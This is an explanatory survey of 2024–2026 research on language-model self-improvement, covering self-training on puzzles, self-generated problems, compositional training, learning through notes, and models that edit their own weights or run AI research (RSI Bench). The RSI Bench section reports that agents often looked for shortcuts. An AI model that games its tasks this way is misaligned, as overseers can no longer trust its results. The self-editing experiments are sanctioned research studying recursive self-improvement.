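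Audrey Huang and colleagues built a theory around this kind of training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score that the model can give its own responses without outside information. In the simplest case, the self-reward is the log-probability of the complete response:

self-reward(response) = log P(response | question)

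"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" uses the term "sharpening mechanism" for cases in which the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best ones. The paper describes the model in these cases as having hidden knowledge, because it would rate a good response highly, but finding one takes too much computation to do for every question. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the weights. Power sampling, which favours complete solutions to which the base model assigns high probability, relies on the same kind of hidden knowledge.

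The theory also explains why sharpening fails on the bat-and-ball problem. The model's most likely answer is wrong, and sharpening has no way to detect the error.

### Closed-loop training against true answers

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it relies on its own judgments. They trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights." If A were a knave, B would have to be a knight, but then B's statement would be false. So A is a knight and B is a knave. The puzzles get much harder as the number of people grows, and a program can generate as many puzzles as needed with known answers.

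The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct" and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same models in the same way but sorted the solutions using the true answers. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

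They also tried adding revision. The model explained what was wrong with a solution, rewrote it and judged it again. When a rejected solution became an accepted one, the two versions formed a training pair. These are the results after one round of training, using the best of the acceptance thresholds they tried:

| Model | Before | Own judgements | Own judgements with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
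| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Qi and colleagues report that training without true answers lowers results by 8 to 13 points. That range compares the 4-billion-weight model's closed-loop results, 40.7% to 44.8%, with its best result from true answers, 53.3%. Part of the gap exists because that best run had an extra stage of training on harder puzzles. The gap is about six points when both methods get one round of training, and 8.5 when both get two stages.

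With revision, the largest model reached 98.5% of the accuracy it reached with true answers, and 87% of the improvement over its starting point. Revision works only if the model corrects more solutions than it spoils. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4-billion-weight model, one revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. The smallest model spoiled almost as many as it corrected. This suggests that larger models might need true answers less, but the evidence comes from a single model on a single kind of puzzle.

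The training mostly made the 4-billion-weight model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Over three rounds, its accuracy on a single try (pass@1) rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 stayed at about 94%. Qi and colleagues take this as support for the sharpening theory.

The method helped less with ordinary reasoning problems. The team also trained the same model on a general collection that included proofs and science questions without checkable answers, and one round raised its MATH500 score by 1.6 points. Doubling the self-generated training examples from 20,000 to 40,000 added little benefit and slightly lowered two of the test scores. The researchers suspect that the model can't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, though they couldn't measure this directly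 without answers to compare.

Using several models might help if they make different mistakes. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models from different companies answer each question in turn, with each model seeing the earlier answers. The last answer was taken as the group's answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems.

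It's not clear why the method works. Each model except the last trains on its own answer, and the update is largest when that answer is least predictive of the group's verdict. This seems more likely to reinforce mistakes than to correct them. But the models take turns going last, and the last model trains on the combined answer, which may account for much of the gain.

### Models that write their own problems

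A long-running loop also needs new problems. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, have the model invent them, but they check the answers differently.

In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a task based on code and then tries to solve it. According to Qi and colleagues, a code executor, which is a program that runs other programs, confirms that the task is valid and checks the solution. If the task is to predict what a short program will output, for instance, the executor can check the answer by running the program. Absolute Zero therefore needs no human-written problems but still relies on an outside verifier. The executor's accuracy stays the same from round to round, which keeps the model's mistakes from becoming its training targets.

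The skills may not carry over well to other kinds of problems, though. Qi and colleagues tested a published Absolute Zero model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. It solved 5.1% of them, while the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.1%. The comparison is rough because Absolute Zero started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions.

In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems for another copy to solve, and the solver's majority answer serves as the answer key, with no executor to check it. The problems are supposed to get harder each round, but the majority is less likely to be right on harder problems. The answer keys therefore tend to get worse over time, even when the loop is working as intended.

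Chen and colleagues use a similar design in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. They reward the solver for matching the majority of its own answers. They considered having the model write an answer with each problem, but saw no reason to trust that answer more than the solver's, since both come from the same weights. They reward the problem-writer when the solver's answers neither all agree nor all differ, which favours problems of medium difficulty, although an ambiguous question can earn the reward too.

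Given only a description of the topic, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Voting suits the multiplication task because a model that is already right four times out of five will usually have the correct answer in the majority. A control run that rewarded only the layout of the answer reached just 82.6% on multiplication, but it reached 55.3% on linear equations, so most of the gain on equations had little to do with finding the right solution.

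### Building hard answers from easy ones

A model can avoid judging hard answers if it can put them together from easy ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* studies this approach, which closely resembles iterated amplification but has no human expert to split the questions. Each round works as follows:

1. A program takes a hard problem and a ready-made plan for splitting it into parts.
2. The current model answers each part.
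3. A rule combines the answers into an answer to the whole problem.
4. A filter may discard the example because of its form, but never by consulting the true answer.
5. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, while continuing to practise the easy problems.

The next round uses the updated model and harder problems. In one experiment, a small transformer had to find a route through a chain of rooms drawn as a grid. It first learned to cross single rooms. A program then made answers for two rooms by joining the model's route through each room with the moves along the corridor between them. Over 12 rounds, the chains grew to 13 rooms.

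The outcome depended heavily on how well the model could cross one room at the start:

| Accuracy on one room at the start | Wrong training answers, 2 rooms | Wrong training answers, 13 rooms | Final accuracy on 2–13 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% | 19.4% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 80.9% |

A combined route is correct only if the route through every room is correct. At 79.9% accuracy per room, about 64% of two-room routes are correct, so more than a third of the training answers are wrong from the first round. The stronger model had very few wrong answers to learn from. When the same model instead trained on its own direct attempts at the longer chains, it ended up solving none of them.

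The paper proves a simple bound on these errors:

share of wrong training answers ≤ chance that any part is wrong + chance that the rule fails when every part is right

Even if they contain some errors, the combined answers are better than the model's direct ones whenever the sum on the right is smaller than the model's error rate on the whole problems.

The method can fail in three ways. The first is unreliable parts, and another is a faulty rule, as an experiment with addition shows. The rule split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks separately and wrote the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, it added 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 and produced 33105 instead of 3405, because it did not carry the 1 from the right-hand block. After eight rounds with this rule, the model averaged 33.5% on numbers of 8 to 23 digits. With a filter that discarded every sum in which a carry crossed between blocks,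 it averaged 93.7%.

The rule that produced the training answers is right on only about 23% of the test sums. The model became much more accurate than the rule because it had practised carrying within blocks and apparently learned to do it at any position.

The third failure is a lack of coverage, which filtering can't fix. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated digit. When a program joins 01111 and 11200, the result contains six 1s in a row, but the rule takes the longer of the two separate runs and gives four. Discarding such cases removes the wrong answers, but it also leaves no training examples with a run longer than those in their parts. The final model almost always failed when a run across the join was three digits longer than the longest run in either part.

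The method also worked with language models. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned 119 single text-processing commands, then trained on sequences of two, three and four commands that it had put together itself. It reached 83% to 94% accuracy on sequences of two to six commands, compared with at most 11% for a model trained on its own direct attempts. Coverage again mattered, as accuracy averaged 46% on sequences made entirely of commands that had never appeared in a training sequence, even though the model had practised each command on its own.

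On questions that require several facts, such as "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", the method beat direct self-training by 11 to 17 points. Weak performance on the parts of each question limited the method. Even for the largest model, with 9 billion weights, only 65% of the first round's training answers were correct.

In these experiments, people give the model a good deal of outside knowledge, though not the answers. They provide the plan for splitting each problem and usually the rule for combining the parts. Where the rule always works, the untrained model generally outperformed the final one if it could follow the plan during the test. In those cases, training mainly taught the model to do in one step what it could already do in several.

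Imperfect answers like these can be enough to start reinforcement learning, which needs a few initial successes. In the test with five string operations, reinforcement learning alone never produced a success. After brief training on the combined answers, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning brought the model to 19.2%. On a programming task where ordinary reinforcement learning also worked, a model first trained this way reached 55.6% with half the generation budget that ordinary reinforcement learning needed to reach 54.3%. However, a verifier checked the answers during the reinforcement learning stage.

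### Whether the gains compound

In two studies, the gains from self-training shrank over repeated rounds rather than compounding. In Qi and colleagues' three rounds on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the 4-billion-weight model gained 9.7 points, then 2.6, then 0.8. Feng and colleagues' group of models also levelled off with repeated training.

The model might simply have learned all it could from a fixed set of puzzles, but Qi and colleagues' results rule this out. They repeated the later rounds with the same puzzles and true answers in place of the model's own verdicts:

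| Verdicts used in the last round | Accuracy after two rounds | Accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| True answers | 53.2% | 52.6% |

The model could still have learned a lot from the puzzles, but its own verdicts limited its progress, even though its judgement had improved after the first round.

Compositional training extended the range of problems the model could solve for longer, because the model didn't have to recognise a correct answer to a hard problem. Accuracy on six-command sequences rose by 21 points between the first and third rounds. But the later rounds built longer sequences from the model's own shorter ones, and the share of wrong training answers grew from 9% to 30%. If that share kept growing at the same rate, most of the training answers would soon be wrong.

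So far, gains from closed-loop training add up over a few rounds but do not compound. For the gains to continue, a model's judgement would have to improve at least as fast as its problems get harder, and the model would have to get better at spotting the mistakes it tends to make. The 12-billion-weight model's success with revision is the best sign that scale could help. That model was the largest to train on its own judgements in any of these experiments, and the strongest current models are far more capable.

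## Whether results found by thinking become lasting ability

A model that solves a hard problem may be no better at solving problems than before. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, and somebody saves one of its solutions. The model can then answer that problem every time by looking it up, but it still solves other problems of the same kind only once in a hundred tries. It has gained an ability only if its success rate on those other problems rises.

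How long a result lasts depends on where it is stored. Chen and colleagues rank the improvements a system can make during use by how long they last. A revised answer is lost when the conversation ends, and a temporary adjustment to the weights lasts for a session. Changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, notes and code around the model, can accumulate indefinitely. A saved note can therefore last as long as a permanent change to the weights, but researchers disagree about whether it can have the same effect.

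### How thinking can teach anything new

*Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), by the Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo, reviews evidence that people learn without new information from outside, by explaining things to themselves, imagining events, drawing analogies and reasoning. This puzzles psychologists because such thinking seems to give people nothing new to learn from. Training a model on its own reasoning raises the same puzzle, since everything in the reasoning came from the model.

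A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she must avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, without realising that she should avoid it today. Other conclusions are much harder to see. If everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and Sarah loves Taylor Swift, then everyone loves Sarah. Since everyone therefore loves someone, everyone loves everyone, and so Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris.

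Lombrozo answers that the information was already in the mind, but in a form the person couldn't use. A number is easier to recognize as even when written as 1,994 than as MCMXCIV, although both contain the same information. Thinking puts old information into a new form, which supports new conclusions and actions. Nobody can do this in advance for everything they know, because the consequences are endless and most will never matter.

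Lombrozo also cites research on why writing out steps helps language models. Suppose a model has read texts that connect A with B and others that connect B with C, but none that connect A with C. It may guess badly when asked directly how A relates to C, but do well if it writes down B first. If a developer then trains the model on the conclusion, its training data now connects A with C. A model can therefore learn from its own reasoning without receiving new facts, but it can also learn false conclusions if it starts from false premises.

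In one of Lombrozo's examples, GPT-4 says that 420 is not 60% of 700, then calculates 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrects itself. A person might remember this correction the next day, whereas GPT-4 would answer the same question in a new conversation with unchanged weights.

### Byrnes's case that understanding must be in the weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this difference severely limits what models can do. He accepts that they make good use of a context full of familiar concepts. But he thinks a model can work fluently with a large set of new, interlocking concepts only after training has put them in its weights.

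Byrnes proposes a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. Developers train a model only on text from before the subject existed, or on modern text with every trace of it removed. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, let it write unlimited notes, and ask it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

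His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, so a student must understand matrix multiplication before she can understand eigenvectors. A student who studies for weeks changes her brain as she goes, so she already understands the earlier chapters when she reads the later ones.

A language model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, such as the 64 in the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5. Each layer builds on the layers below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. Nothing passes from a higher layer back to a lower one except through the tokens that the model writes. Byrnes concludes that the model has to understand the whole subject again for every token, in a few dozen steps. Writing notes doesn't remove this limit, because the model has to understand them in the same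 way as any other text. If a mathematician could send her notes back to herself before she had studied the subject, she would still need weeks to understand them.

He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on pretraining data, that models tend to fall back on familiar concepts in very original work, and that they struggle with large private codebases full of unusual connections. These observations fit his view, but they have other explanations. Pretraining data is valuable for many reasons, and a model may fail on a large codebase because it didn't read the relevant file.

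If Byrnes is right, a data centre full of models with long contexts could not found new sciences on its own, even if it ran for the equivalent of a century, because the models would have nowhere to store the concepts they invented.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

A critic of the argument replied that writing tokens removes the limit on the number of steps. A model with 64 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to 640,000 layer computations in sequence. But each token can carry only a little information from the top layer back to the bottom one, at most 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

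A model might use that narrow connection well by writing an explanation of matrices that suits its own way of processing text. Its early layers would turn the explanation into an internal summary that the model could use at every later token. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that work and train the model to detect when it hasn't understood something. The critic admitted that current models are bad at this, and Byrnes doubts that any explanation could convey eigenvectors in a single pass through the layers. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would require pretraining a capable model on carefully filtered text.

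Another reply is that most useful work doesn't require inventing a field like linear algebra. A model with a million-token context that reserved 600,000 tokens for notes and added 2,000 a day could work for 300 days before running out of room, and it could keep longer documents in files to read when needed. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method. Byrnes's argument is about inventing concepts, so he could accept that notes are enough for much office work.

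Developers can also train the model on what it worked out. Byrnes agrees that this would be real learning, since it changes the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of models could keep inventing useful concepts and learning them this way. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. Developers reduce it by mixing old material with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). An experimental Google design, Titans, adds a small memory network whose weights update during use whenever the input is surprising.

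### What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 establish

Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much a model can find. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, which means that it neither expands nor shrinks small areas. It also has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v). The conjecture held that a polynomial map always has such an inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. A counterexample can be checked by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), described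 it as extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

The other result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

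Even if the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, as sceptics argue, a trained model could still go beyond human knowledge, because the base model can produce a vast number of things nobody has written. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 mathematical techniques from its pretraining text, and a proof needs six of them in the right order. There are 10^18 possible sequences, and mathematicians have tried very few of them. The model could therefore prove something new just by combining known techniques.

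It couldn't do so by trying every sequence, which would take over 30,000 years at a million sequences per second. It would need a good sense of which steps are promising, and Tao's remark suggests that Fable had one. We can't tell from the discoveries whether such a sense comes from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model a very large number of tries at the same problems.

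The proofs also can't show whether either model became more capable, because a proof is valid whether or not the model that found it improved. To show a gain in ability, researchers would have to compare the model's success on other hard problems before and after finding the proof, without the proof in its context.

The Riemann proof is evidence that saved notes are useful in practice. Its 17 million lines would not fit in the contexts of one to two million tokens that several companies offered at the start of 2026, even at one token per line. Most of the proof must have been in files at any given time, and the Lean checker made it safe to rely on a saved step without working through it again.

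It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, because Claude's pretraining presumably included a lot of number theory. A better test would be a proof based on a large theory that the model invented and then used in new conversations.

Future models can learn from the published proofs, as they do from papers by people. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed a 76,000-line version that was posted five days after the original and is over 200 times shorter. The shorter version should be much better training material.

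### Training a model to skip the steps

Iterated amplification depends on a model learning to give answers directly that it first reached slowly. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model that is now very old. They had the model answer each question several times by a slow method, and kept an answer only if most of the attempts agreed on it. They then trained the model to give those answers directly, without the reasoning.

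In one task, the model had to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". It got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After training, its direct answers were 98.0% correct. It surpassed the method it learned from, probably because the filter removed many wrong answers and the underlying rule was simple. On a task about coin flips, training raised direct accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the 77.2% achieved by rephrasing first.

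The same approach failed on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, likely because these problems need several calculations in a row and a direct answer leaves room for very few. Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, but that can't fully explain the failure. On the last-letter task, training without the filter still gave 87.5% accuracy, even though the slow method was right less than half the time.

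STaR and RLVR avoid this difficulty by training the model to write the steps too, but the model then has to repeat the reasoning every time. For Christiano's loop to work, training must also make some steps unnecessary, as it did when the small transformer learned to merge two rewriting rules into one.

### Learning from a record of someone else's search

A model trained on written steps doesn't always learn the procedure that produced them. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle and turned the programs' steps into chains of thought. Patel then used LoRA to train a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model on these chains of thought. The model learned simple procedures, such as writing Roman numerals and converting units, almost perfectly.

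It failed on cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits and the meaning of each operator is also hidden. The program solves them by trying a possibility until it leads to a contradiction, then going back to try another. It solved 71% of the puzzles, but the model trained on its steps solved between 1% and 7%. Patel tried eleven ways of writing the steps, reinforcement learning, and training on the model's own successes, but none raised the result above 7%.

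The model learned the format of a line of the search, but did not learn to base its decisions on the numbers. It did the arithmetic correctly on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions about what to keep or reject were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one solution, where it had to find a product ending in 4, it correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then wrote on the same line that nothing matched.

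Patel then gave the model the key showing which digit each symbol stands for, so it could work through the puzzle without searching. Accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Giving the model half the key barely helped.

In these experiments, a program carried out the search and the model only read an account of it, so the results leave open whether a model can learn a procedure it can already carry out. Patel got a better result on a puzzle about strings of bits by training the model on searches it had completed successfully itself. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8%, but was about 5% after training on hand-written solutions that skipped the search. Patel writes, "What transfers is search the model can actually run". This is encouraging for self-training, because a model can at least run the solutions it produces itself.

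Patel's evidence doesn't fully support his broader claim that this kind of search can't be taught through a chain of thought. He used a small set of additional weights and allowed at most 7,680 tokens per answer. Reasoning models such as R1-Zero learn to backtrack when an approach fails, at least on mathematics problems.

The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles instead had a model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 possible solutions to cryptarithms and learn to check which of them fitted. The catalogue came from a search run outside the model, so the weights stored the results but not the search procedure. The winning entry scored 92% overall, compared with 85% for Patel's best public entry.

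### Models that edit their own weights

In all of these methods, a training algorithm determines how the weights change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had the model choose the changes itself. They gave Qwen3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a Python session. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test a change or examine its internal activity, but the software blocked all ordinary training.

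In one session, the model saw that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't know when to stop. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction u, a set of numbers with total length 1, that separated the two. It then changed two matrices in the eighth layer by the formula

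new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

The product uᵀW gives the matrix's contribution along u, so the edit weakens that contribution by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the layer used to add 10 units in that direction, it now adds 9.5. Accuracy on problems the model had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an additional check on practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit added 0.5 to a setting in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text, and the setting affects how quickly old information fades from that summary. The original and edited models each answered 490 new problems eight times, using the same random seeds. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, a 6.6-point gain that is far too large to be due to chance.

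The gain coincided with fewer answers running out of tokens. On one problem, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, whereas the edited model finished and got the answer right. This improvement is lasting and requires no extra computation per answer. But the model mostly got better at finishing solutions it could already produce, so the gain is not evidence of new mathematical ability. The gains also did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights.

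Smaller models couldn't do it. Fan and colleagues also tested each model on a damaged copy of itself, in which they had replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise:

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits after they failed | 0% → 0% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 27 billion | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0% → 33.0% |

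The largest model correctly identified the damaged matrix from a value 1,397 times the median, but it limited extreme values in 19 other matrices as well. Limiting them only in the damaged matrix would have worked better, bringing accuracy to 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

A model can also improve itself this way without understanding what it is doing. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion weights proposed edits to itself, and a program kept those that improved its score on practice problems. The best runs raised its accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH500.

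The model said that the edit behind one of the best GSM8K results would undo an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number again. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," copied from an answer to a practice problem. Under one set of conditions, a program that proposed random edits did as well as the model on GSM8K, with a best score of 32.8% against the model's 31.9%. The program did worse on MATH500, so the model's choices were not entirely useless.

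Ling and colleagues also tested whether becoming a better solver made the model a better editor. In some runs, the original model proposed all the edits, and in others the edited model proposed the later ones. The results were about the same. Performance improved from round to round, but most of the gain came from trying many edits and keeping the good ones.

One model reached 59.9% on GSM8K after a change to just 32 numbers. Even at high precision, these take up only 128 bytes, far too little to hold methods for solving word problems. The model must already have had most of that ability, and the edit removed something that was interfering with it.

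Larger models may do better when each edited version writes the next edit. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, ran this loop for five generations with Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion weights. In each generation the model proposed eight edits, and the program kept the one that did best on a fixed set of 500 problems if it beat the current model. The gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and zero in the fifth.

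Picking the best of eight edits also picks some that were just lucky on the 500 problems used for selection. On a separate set of 500, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%, compared with 2.50 points on the selection problems. The number of problems solved at least once in four tries rose by 11. Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model keeps writing useful edits, which is fair for four generations, though the improvements were small and didn't grow.

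### Models that improve other models through research

A model can also contribute to lasting improvement without changing its own weights. If it discovers a better way to train models, developers can use the method for its successor, which keeps the benefit. An experiment can show whether the method works, so the model doesn't have to judge its own idea. Chen and colleagues describe this improvement as compounding across systems instead of within one. They also warn of "scientific amnesia", in which research agents get better results from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of how to do research.

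Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present a test of this kind of work from the AI company Scale. Its name stands for recursive self-improvement. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, including choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the agent can experiment for up to 12 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. A program then scores its submission on a hidden test:

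score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 remaining points and scores 71. A submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. The models did best on infrastructure and post-training tasks. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Yi and Gosai say that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

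They conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The scores alone are not enough to establish this. The best possible result is often a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy, that no researcher could reach, so a score of 30 might be poor on one task and excellent on another. It is also unclear what score would be enough for self-improvement to sustain itself, because a developer can run thousands of agents and keep only their best ideas, while the benchmark averages three attempts.

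The low pretraining scores are more informative, since a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. However, 12 hours on one chip is very little for testing ideas about pretraining. Progress between models was also fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9, nearly five points lower.
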